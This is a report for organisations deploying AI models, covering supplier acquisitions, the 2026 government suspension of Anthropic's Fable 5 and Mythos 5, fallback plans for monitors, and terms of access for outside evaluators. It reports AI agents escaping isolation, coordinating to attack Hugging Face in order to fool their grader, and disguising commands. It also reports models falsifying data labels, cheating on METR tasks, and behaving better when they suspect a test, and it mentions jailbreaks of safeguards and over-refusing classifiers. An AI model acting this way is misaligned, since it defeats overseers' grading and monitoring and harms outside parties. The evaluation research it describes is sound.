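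Close ties between a developer and a tester can also accidentally spoil a test. handyai reports in *Model Drop* that Cursor withdrew its own test suite, CursorBench, from the launch of Grok 4.5 after disclosing that a snapshot of Cursor's code had got into the training data. This was honest, but it left customers without the test when they most needed it. handyai also reports that Grok 4.5 scored 62% on a version of the coding test DeepSWE that the provider ran, and 53% on a newer version run on neutral terms. The versions may differ in difficulty, so the gap is only weak evidence that providers inflate their own models' scores.

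There is also a good case for OpenAI's purchase. OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its platform for AI agents, where customers who would never buy a separate testing tool might use them. It has more engineers and computing power than a start-up, and it knows a great deal about how its own models fail. A start-up can also run out of money, which would leave its customers without a tool. Promptfoo's open-source code offers some protection against bias, because anyone can inspect the tests or keep a copy of the current version, though they would have to maintain that copy themselves.

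How much independence a customer needs from the provider depends on what it wants to show. A bank checking whether yesterday's update broke its loan-screening software loses little by using the provider's testing tool, as long as it writes its own test cases and keeps the results. If the bank is choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic, or defending that choice to a regulator, it needs evidence that does not depend entirely on software owned by one of them.

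No public evidence appears to show that Promptfoo has favoured OpenAI's models since the purchase, and a customer can check for itself. Suppose the bank collects 200 answers from each of two models, all of which its staff judged faulty without knowing which model wrote them. The tool then passes 16 of the faulty answers from the owner's model (8%) and 6 of those from the rival's (3%). The difference is five percentage points, with a standard error of

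√(0.08 × 0.92 / 200 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 200) ≈ 0.023

The 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 9.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Favouritism is one possible explanation, but the two models may also make different kinds of mistakes, and some kinds are harder to spot. The bank should read the 22 answers before it accuses anyone.

### The review to run on hearing of a deal

The review should start as soon as there is a credible report of a deal. That would have given Cursor's customers more than six months before the proposed cutoff, instead of 76 days.

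1. **Find the contracts affected.** The organisation lists the product, each model provider behind it and each tool that tests or records it. It checks who can cancel after a change of control, with how much notice, and whether the new owner has to honour existing promises. Some of the important contracts will be between other companies. A Cursor customer could not read Cursor's agreement with OpenAI, but it could ask Cursor in April whether a sale would put the supply of models at risk.
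2. **Trace the data.** The organisation finds out who holds its prompts, code, logs and test results, and whether the new owner may train models on them. It exports what it must keep before it asks for anything to be deleted. It also needs someone who can object quickly to new recipients. Cognition, for example, gives customers at least 15 days' notice before another company starts processing their data on its behalf, and the same number of days to object on reasonable data-protection grounds. A committee that meets once a month could miss that deadline.
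3. **Check the independence of the tests.** For each test used to approve a model, the organisation records who wrote the cases, who grades the answers and who stores the results. If one of these is now the model's provider, it repeats a sample with another tool or with human graders.
4. **Work back from the earliest deadline.** If choosing another supplier takes 30 days and revalidating its model takes 60, the organisation needs 90 days. To be ready by 12 November, it would have had to start on 14 August, the day SpaceX completed its purchase and two weeks before OpenAI gave notice.
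5. **Decide whether to stay or leave.** A named person makes the decision, records the reasons and sets a date to look at it again.

Some findings justify leaving at once. If the new owner's data terms are unacceptable, waiting only gives it more data. Staying until the last week also gains nothing if a tool has a fixed closing date, as Humanloop did.

A threatened cutoff is different, because the companies may settle. A Cursor customer that moved all its programmers to another tool in September would have paid for a complete migration to avoid a cutoff that never happened. It would have done better to stay and prepare an alternative. If preparing costs €20,000, and losing the tool unprepared would cost €150,000 more than losing it prepared, then preparing is worthwhile when the chance of losing the tool is above about 13% (20,000 / 150,000). After OpenAI's announcement in August, few customers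 could have put the chance lower than that.

An organisation that stays should repeat the review when the terms change, even if the change is good news. A review completed in September would not have covered the new protections in the agreement of 2 December.

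## Keeping oversight working when access is cut off suddenly

OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days to prepare for a cutoff that never happened. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to its two newest models without warning, because the US government had given Anthropic only about 90 minutes' notice.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).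 Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave the order in a private letter. He required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the letter gave no basis for that fear, as News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) noted.

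More of the government's reasons came out over the following days. Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had reportedly raised it with senior officials. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. In July, the head of the export control bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which does not appear to be public.

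Anthropic objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness and that the software flaws involved were minor. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new model launches. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken to technical staff involved, also doubted that the problem was unique to Anthropic's models. Without the government's evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether officials knew of something worse.

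### The terms of the return

On 26 June, the government let a list of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted all controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models before release.

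The service behaved differently when it came back. Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the technique Amazon reported in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days, some users complained that coding tasks had become more restricted and that the model would not answer basic biology questions. A customer who had tested Fable 5 on 10 June therefore needed to test it again in July, even though the model's name had not changed.

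### What happened on the cloud hosts

Customers who reached the models through a cloud company lost them too. About four hours after the order, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions" (Pingoru's copy of the notice, *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia*, 2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout its coding assistant, Copilot, on the same day. Neither company withdrew any other Claude model. Bedrock restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, and Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry did so soon after.

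AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page for Bedrock customers gives 9 June 2027 as the model's earliest end-of-life date. A date like this limits only planned retirement, so it did not help customers in June 2026.

Some customers may not have noticed the loss immediately. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that running sessions failed while new requests quietly fell back to another model. This is only one report, and the newsletter does not appear to have measured how often this happened. A quiet fallback would be a serious problem for oversight, because a monitor would keep producing verdicts from a model nobody had approved for that job.

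The best-documented losses were in security work. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, and many were using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Nearly 150 security leaders signed Stamos's open letter asking the government to reverse the order, fearing that attackers would keep using similar tools while defenders lost access. A British MP, Al Carns, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had also been using Fable 5.

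Nobody seems to have published figures for the harm. According to Forrester's *Total Recall*, the effect on most businesses was probably small because few had built a three-day-old model into their products. That seems right, but it also means June 2026 was a mild test. An order six months after launch would have disrupted far more monitors, test graders and automated workflows.

### Three cut-offs aimed at particular customers

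An overseer can also lose a model that stays available to other users. In February 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused contract terms allowing any lawful use of its models. Anthropic objected to their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The label prevents contractors from using Anthropic's models in their work for the US military, even though Anthropic is willing to sell to them. Anthropic was still fighting the label in court in mid-June, so contractors should check for later rulings. Those with both military and civilian customers may need to keep two approved models.

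In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in regions it does not serve, such as China. The rule applies wherever the company operates. A recruitment agency in Singapore could therefore lose Claude if a Chinese investor bought a majority of its parent company.

Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its API for breaking its terms of service. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. This precedent is useful to customers because it separates access for testing from access for building products. A bank could ask for a contract clause that makes the same distinction, so that it can finish its tests and reopen old cases after a commercial dispute ends its ordinary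 service.

A customer can anticipate some of these losses by considering who owns it, whom it works for and how it uses the model, but doing so would not have helped in June 2026.

### Nineteen days against an uptime target

Many companies set an uptime target for services they depend on. A target of 99.9% allows for

0.001 × 365 × 24 ≈ 8.8 hours

of failure a year. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days, or 456 hours, which would use up the allowance for 52 years. Over a single year, it would reduce uptime to about 94.8%.

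Even if the bank estimates the chance of such a loss at only 2% a year, the average loss is 0.02 × 456 ≈ 9 hours a year, slightly more than the target allows for all ordinary faults. Staff can wait out a ten-minute fault, but after a day without a monitor they need another way to check the system's answers.

The bank should therefore decide how long it can do without each control. It might allow four hours for a monitor for discriminatory refusals and two weeks for a model that grades a quarterly test. Each control then needs a fallback that the bank can start within its time limit.

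### What to do when access disappears

The bank should write this sequence down beforehand and give each step to a named person:

1. **Identify the affected controls.** Staff look for every system that calls the lost model, whether directly, through a host or inside a bought product. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to customers, adds aliases, routing rules and test environments to the search. Monitors come first, because the systems they watch may still be running.
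2. **Stop or narrow automated decisions.** If the bank has lost its loan-screening model, loan officers take over. If it has lost only the monitor, it can limit the screening model to small loans, or let it recommend approvals but not refusals. AI agents should lose permission to do anything that staff can't reverse.
3. **Switch to the fallback.** Staff turn off any automatic rerouting they have not approved. They also check whether the bank's data rules and promises to customers allow the substitute.
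4. **Retest.** The bank runs a short emergency test on saved cases before it relies on the substitute, and then carries out the full revalidation described earlier.
5. **Record what happened.** The record includes when access ended, when staff noticed, which substitute they used, who approved it, and which decisions went unchecked.
6. **Decide on return.** When the old model comes back, the bank treats it as a changed model until it has passed the same tests again.

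The bank stops or limits decisions before switching models because an untested substitute can do more damage than a delay. Some systems are exceptions. If a hospital uses a model to warn staff about dangerous drug combinations, turning it off could harm patients within hours, and a mediocre substitute may be better than none. The hospital should make that choice in advance, with the people who understand the risk.

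Even an emergency test that finds no serious mistakes in 300 independent cases shows only, with 95% confidence, that the true rate of such mistakes is below about 1%. That may be good enough for a week in which loan officers review every refusal, but it would not justify restoring full automation.

Testers also have to look for refusals. When Fable 5's safety classifiers block a request on Bedrock, the response has an ordinary success code, with the refusal marked inside it. A monitor that counts only error codes would therefore record a blocked check as a completed one. AWS warns that Fable 5 refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models. The bank's software should send refused items to a person, and the bank should track their number.

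Deciding whether to return to the original model after access is restored can be difficult, because the substitute may be working well by then. In July 2026, a customer had to weigh Fable 5's better performance against its extra refusals and the chance that Lutnick would restore the controls. One reasonable choice was to return to Fable 5 for tasks where it was much better and keep the substitute for monitoring, where a second interruption would do more harm.

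### When ten people replace a monitor

Suppose a company's customer-service AI sends 10,000 messages a day, and another model checks all of them for wrong or harmful advice. The company loses the monitor and puts ten people on the job. Each can check 200 messages a day, which leaves about 2.4 minutes per message in an eight-hour shift. Together they cover

(10 × 200) / 10,000 = 20%

of the messages. Full coverage would take 50 people.

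The company can choose the 20% at random or by risk. The table illustrates choosing by risk, using invented fault rates and assuming that reviewers spot every fault in what they read.

| Type of message | Sent each day | Faulty | Reviewed | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, such as advice to customers in debt | 600 | 30 (5%) | 600 | 30 |
| Medium risk, such as refunds | 2,400 | 24 (1%) | 1,050 | 10.5 |
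| Low risk, such as opening hours | 7,000 | 7 (0.1%) | 350 | 0.35 |
| Total | 10,000 | 61 | 2,000 | About 41 |

Checking a random 20% would catch about 12 of the 61 faults. Choosing what to check by risk catches more than three times as many with the same staff.

The 350 daily reviews of randomly chosen low-risk messages find just one fault every three days, but without them nobody would know if the company's idea of what is low-risk was wrong or had gone out of date. If the fault rate in that group rose to 1%, reviewers would have a 97% chance of finding at least one fault on the first day (1 − 0.99³⁵⁰).

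The sorting must not depend on the lost model. Simple rules are enough, such as sending every message that mentions debt, illness or a complaint to the high-risk group. The company should prepare these rules while the monitor still works, so that it can compare their results with the monitor's.

Reducing the number of AI-written messages may help more than hiring reviewers. If the company replaces half of them with fixed text that staff have already approved, the same ten people can check 40% of the rest. The company should also save the messages they don't reach, which would total 152,000 after 19 days at full volume. A restored or replacement monitor could check these later, and the company could then at least correct bad advice that customers had not yet acted on.

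### Choosing a fallback

The table compares four fallbacks. The ratings are judgements, since there seems to be no good published comparison of their costs.

| Fallback | Cost | Capability | Shared causes of failure | Provider-side safeguards lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model on another host | Low: a second contract and account | Nearly the same | Provider faults, orders against the model, disputes with the provider | Few, though filters and logging may differ |
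| Another provider's model | Moderate: a second set of instructions and tests | Often similar, but individual decisions differ | Orders against a whole class of models; a cloud company both providers use | The old provider's, replaced by the new one's |
| Open-weight model on own machines | High: hardware and skilled staff, even when idle | Usually lower, but perhaps enough for a narrow task | Few with the provider; mainly the deployer's own faults | All of them |
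| Manual work | Low to keep ready, high per item | Good on difficult cases, poor on volume | Staff shortages and skills that fade | None that reviewers need, though the automatic checks go too |

A second host protects customers against the first host's faults and retirement dates, but it did not help in June 2026 because every host lost the model. Ordinary faults can also spread across hosts. On 30 July, a problem at the model's upstream provider disrupted Fable 5 in GitHub Copilot (GitHub, *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors*, 2026).

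Another provider's model is a better safeguard, as long as the two don't become unavailable for the same reason. During the suspension, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. A customer who had planned to move from Anthropic's newest model to OpenAI's would have had access to neither. Older models from both companies remained available, so the easiest substitute for Fable 5 was probably Anthropic's own Opus 4.8. A bank should therefore keep the previous model approved after it adopts a new one, although this would not help if the provider closed the bank's whole account.

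European customers have a particular reason to prepare. The only reason Anthropic turned the models off for Americans was that it couldn't tell them apart from everyone else. Forrester expects that providers may have to collect users' citizenship information. If they do, a future order could cut off a bank in Frankfurt, its regulator and any foreign employees of an American company, while US customers keep full service.

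Forrester calls it a mistake to react by moving everything to a provider outside the US, because that provider's government can intervene too. It recommends software that can send work to several providers, fallbacks that customers have already tested, and a list of every workflow that depends on a specific model. It also suggests exploring providers in other regions as backups. These steps are sensible, but software that can reach five providers helps little if a bank has approved only one of their models.

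An open-weight model on the bank's own machines is the only AI fallback here that a provider can't switch off. But the bank would have to take over work the provider or host used to do, such as installing filters, watching for stolen credentials and repairing security faults. It would also have to arrange any safety review of the model's prompts and answers, which AWS carries out for Fable 5.1.

Downloading a model doesn't give the bank control over how its maker trained it. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) set a much higher standard, "fully open and sovereign", which requires the data, code and settings behind every training step to be public so that someone else could rebuild the model. They met this standard for a reranker, a small model that sorts search results by relevance, and ran most of their experiments on a handful of graphics processors.

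The project is encouraging for anyone who wants a narrow monitor of their own, although a bank could survive a cut-off with less independence. Lin and colleagues trained their model without using outputs from any other company's model, an approach that would avoid the contract bans on training with a provider's outputs. But a reranker is a long way from a model that can judge loan decisions, and the team expects early systems to combine open components with commercial models.

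For loan screening, the bank could keep an older model from the same provider, a tested model from another provider, and enough trained loan officers to handle urgent cases. A self-hosted model is easier to justify for a monitor that performs a narrow task and has to work every day. The bank should use each fallback for a small share of real work, perhaps one day a month, because staff forget procedures and a model that passed its tests in January may have been retired by June.

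### The case for being able to withdraw a model

Cutting off access suddenly is one of the strongest forms of oversight, even though it can also threaten oversight. If a model turns out to help people attack hospitals or power grids, a provider that runs it on its own servers can withdraw it worldwide within hours, which nobody can do once thousands of people have downloaded a model.

Many people who disagree about June 2026 accept this argument. Days before the order, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that nobody should deploy an advanced model without a reliable off switch, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

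The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House introduced on 23 July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order this after certain incidents, including a loss of control or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. An opinion article in CyberScoop objects that the problem of unpredictable AI agents won't be that simple to fix.

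Critics of the June order mostly objected to how the government used its power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal basis plausible but called the letter "standardless". According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler later confirmed that such letters don't need the sign-off from other departments that a licence application gets. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of writing rules that apply to everyone.

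The order may also have gone beyond the law. Someone who uses a model through an API never receives its weights, and export rules have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore finds it a considerable stretch to call access to Fable 5 an export. Commerce could reply that people can copy a model's abilities through distillation without receiving its weights. No court has settled the question in this case. Legion LegalTech, a customer that lost access, sued the government on 23 June but dropped the case after the models became available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

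Poor procedure can weaken oversight as well as inconvenience customers. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, who may have included some of the people best able to fix the safeguards. Security researchers also worried that developers trying to avoid a similar order would remove abilities that defenders need. The new classifier's false alarms during debugging suggest that this worry was reasonable.

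A fair procedure can't always include advance notice, since a warning would give attackers time to use a dangerous model before losing access. But the government can give written reasons soon afterwards, set a date to review the order, and let vetted defenders keep their access from the start. In June, some US organisations waited two weeks to be allowed back. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, would go part of the way towards a fair procedure. It would require an order to be proportionate to the incident and the developer to preserve the model's weights and operating records. The developer would also have to tell users about the order and how it might affect them, as far as practicable.

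Those protections might not have applied in June. The known facts about Fable 5 include no deaths, large losses or loss of control, so the government would probably still have had to use export controls. As currently written, the bill also leaves out open-weight models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. That makes a bank's self-run fallback more secure, but it exempts the models that are hardest to withdraw.

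A deployer can reduce this conflict by choosing a fallback no more powerful than the task requires. A model that checks loan recommendations for unequal treatment doesn't need to be good at finding software vulnerabilities. If the bank keeps a modest model on its own machines and rents the most powerful ones, it can keep monitoring its decisions during a suspension. The provider or a government can still withdraw a dangerous model.

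## Securing access for external evaluators and researchers

An external evaluator that loses access to a model usually can't switch to another, as a bank could, because it is studying that particular model. It also has less bargaining power than a large customer, since it brings the provider little money and sometimes reports problems with the model.

Customers rely on external evaluators for checks they can't run themselves. A bank that uses a model to screen loan applications can compare how the model treats men and women, but it can't check whether the model misbehaved during training. For that, it has to use the provider's launch documents and whatever outside testers have published. How useful those findings are depends on the terms the testers worked under.

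### The terms behind a result

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, or covertly working against their developers. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Apollo had three days with a near-final version and could read its reasoning on two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But 41% to 51% of samples included a remark that it might be in a test, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Given this awareness and the short testing window, Apollo concluded in *Scheming research* that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

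Anyone who saw only the two percentages would have thought Astra was about 200 times safer. Readers of an evaluation therefore need to know how long the testers had and whether they saw the model's reasoning. They also need to know exactly which version was tested, because a provider can change a near-final model before release.

The terms of access also determine whether evaluators test a model with its safeguards on. Tests with safeguards measure what an ordinary user can get from the service, while tests without them measure what the model could do for someone who got past them. If a model refuses to help design a weapon when its safeguards are on, that doesn't show that it lacks the knowledge.

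Computing budgets can change results just as much. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a simulated hacking exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the highest budget. A tester limited to the smaller budget would have underestimated the danger.

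Testers also need full records of each run. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a human would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some tasks. When METR excluded these successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

The other terms affect what the public learns, because they may let a provider redact or delay a report. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. This is reasonable for a security hole, because early publication would help attackers, but both sides need to agree on a limit beforehand. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally allows 90 days.

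Evaluators who depend on a provider for fees or for access to its models have a reason to judge it leniently. METR depends on providers mainly for access. It doesn't take payment from companies for its independent assessments, and it reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But AI companies give it model access and free tokens, which they could stop providing.

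### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work under this arrangement.

The team's six members have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk-assessment teams, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

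METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

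The right to comment gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, because an unjustified redaction could embarrass it. The architecture category may still cause disputes, because whether a model does all its reasoning in readable text is partly a question of architecture, and it matters a great deal to anyone who monitors that text.

These terms apply to METR. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Its evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish, so it matters which "independent evaluators" examined a Claude model.

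In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

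Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, which partly address the criticism. METR can publish unwelcome findings and complain about redactions. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but unlike a bank, Anthropic can end the arrangement.

### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly pledged employee-like access on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: Apollo, METR, the nonprofit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. The published terms for two of them are considerably narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

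| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| What the team sees | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected evaluations, many transcripts and safety documents |
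| What the company may redact | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limits on publication | None beyond the redactions | Employees' statements need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence | No results on internal-only models |
| What the team may say about limits | Whether a redaction was justified | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | What it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions |

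In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce states that its access "is not comparable" to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. It pays for computing but not for Transluce's work.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious limit, because these are the models outsiders know least about. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on a bad result, but the public may never learn of it. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to this committee, not only to the executives it is assessing.

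Apollo plans to test four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear case would disprove this claim, whoever chose the records, but confirming it is much harder. If OpenAI picks the records, finding no subversion in them shows little about the rest. Even if Apollo could draw 3,000 sessions at random from a million and found no subversion, the million could still include about 1,000 cases.

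According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, said OpenAI viewed its pilot with Apollo as covering only one part of one model's training. Apollo considers the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. It went ahead partly because it is allowed to explain the limits publicly, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential to the pilot.

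OpenAI limited the first phase of METR's assignment to its largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can sample checkpoints, training records and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. Choosing what to examine gives METR a better chance of finding failures that OpenAI didn't know to look for.

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says the arrangement is a lot like contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may well make the models safer, but customers shouldn't count it as an independent audit.

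NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz agrees, but credits OpenAI for choosing credible partners when nobody had forced it to. OpenAI also has a practical reason to start small, since it is new to hosting outsiders. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. If OpenAI keeps the same limits then, it will be hard to attribute them to the program being new.

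### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

The best-documented outside investigation so far followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through software that OpenAI provided for installing packages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets.

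OpenAI gave three investigators access, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research who was working for METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, gives preliminary answers to seven agreed questions, such as how the agents collaborated and why they joined the attack. OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents from training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat.

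The investigators had planned to spend two days on site. After they questioned how OpenAI had put together the data, the company invited them back for two more days, and then for another two to examine a more complete set of transcripts. The extra time let them correct at least one mistake. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in the agents' plan. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that gave hundreds of others their assignments.

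Six days on site was still very little time for three investigators to review more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. To read the transcripts alone, each would have had to get through about 72 a day (1,300 / 18), and every transcript was extremely long. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The transcripts weren't fully reliable either, because agents had successfully disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

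The investigation was still valuable. In July, The Decoder summarised OpenAI's account as agents breaking into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the exercises. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. A company that accepted the first explanation might respond by hiding the answers better, but the investigators' conclusion suggests a different problem, which is that agents will attack an outside company to influence their own grades.

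OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI also wrote its own report, which the investigators did not see before publication and did not check.

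METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free API credits. More unusually, it admits that the relationship affected its judgements during drafting and redaction. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for the disclosure, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been more critical without that concern.

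The attack also supports the case for testing models before they are finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught it. Some of the agents OpenAI launched in those experiments ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had evaluated in June. On 9 July, the day after the message board appeared, Apollo published an assessment that reported no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. An evaluator who only queries a model can't see that the package software lets a thousand copies of the model talk to one another.

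### Testers who get the public version

Most researchers have no special agreement with a provider, so they use the same service as everyone else, including its filters. The biology software company LatchBio found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of the 100 tasks on one test. Even if all seven answers were right, the model's true ability on the whole test could be anywhere from 7% to 100%.

Someone has to decide how to score the blocked tasks. Suppose a researcher sends 100 tasks to Fable 5, which answers 60 and gets 48 right. The filters block the other 40 and pass them to the older Opus 4.8, which gets 20 right.

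| How the researcher treats blocked tasks | Score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures | 48% | What a user gets from Fable 5 itself |
| Leaves them out | 80% (48 / 60) | Accuracy on the tasks the filters let through |
| Counts the older model's answers | 68% (48 + 20) | What a user gets from the whole service |

All three scores are defensible, but none measures Fable 5's ability on the full test. Without the blocks, it could have scored anywhere from 48% to 88%, depending on how many of the 40 blocked tasks it got right.

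Refusals can make a capable model look weak on a test of useful research skills, or safe on a test of dangerous knowledge, even though it may still reveal that knowledge to someone who gets past the filter. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state how many samples refusals compromised. With a service like Fable 5, researchers should also record which model answered each task.

Providers are understandably reluctant to turn filters off whenever a tester complains, because a biology tester and a would-be attacker may send the same question, and a filter that checks only the question can't tell them apart. A provider can make exceptions for people it has vetted, but it then chooses who can test its models properly. A biologist unknown to the provider may be the person most likely to notice that a filter blocks ordinary cancer research.

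### What happened to research on Twitter and Facebook

Researchers have lost access to private platforms before. Twitter used to let academics download up to 10 million posts a month for free. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it announced that it would end free access to its API. The new $100-a-month plan allowed 10,000 posts, a thousandth of the old academic limit, and Wired reported that the cheapest plan for large organisations would cost $42,000 a month.

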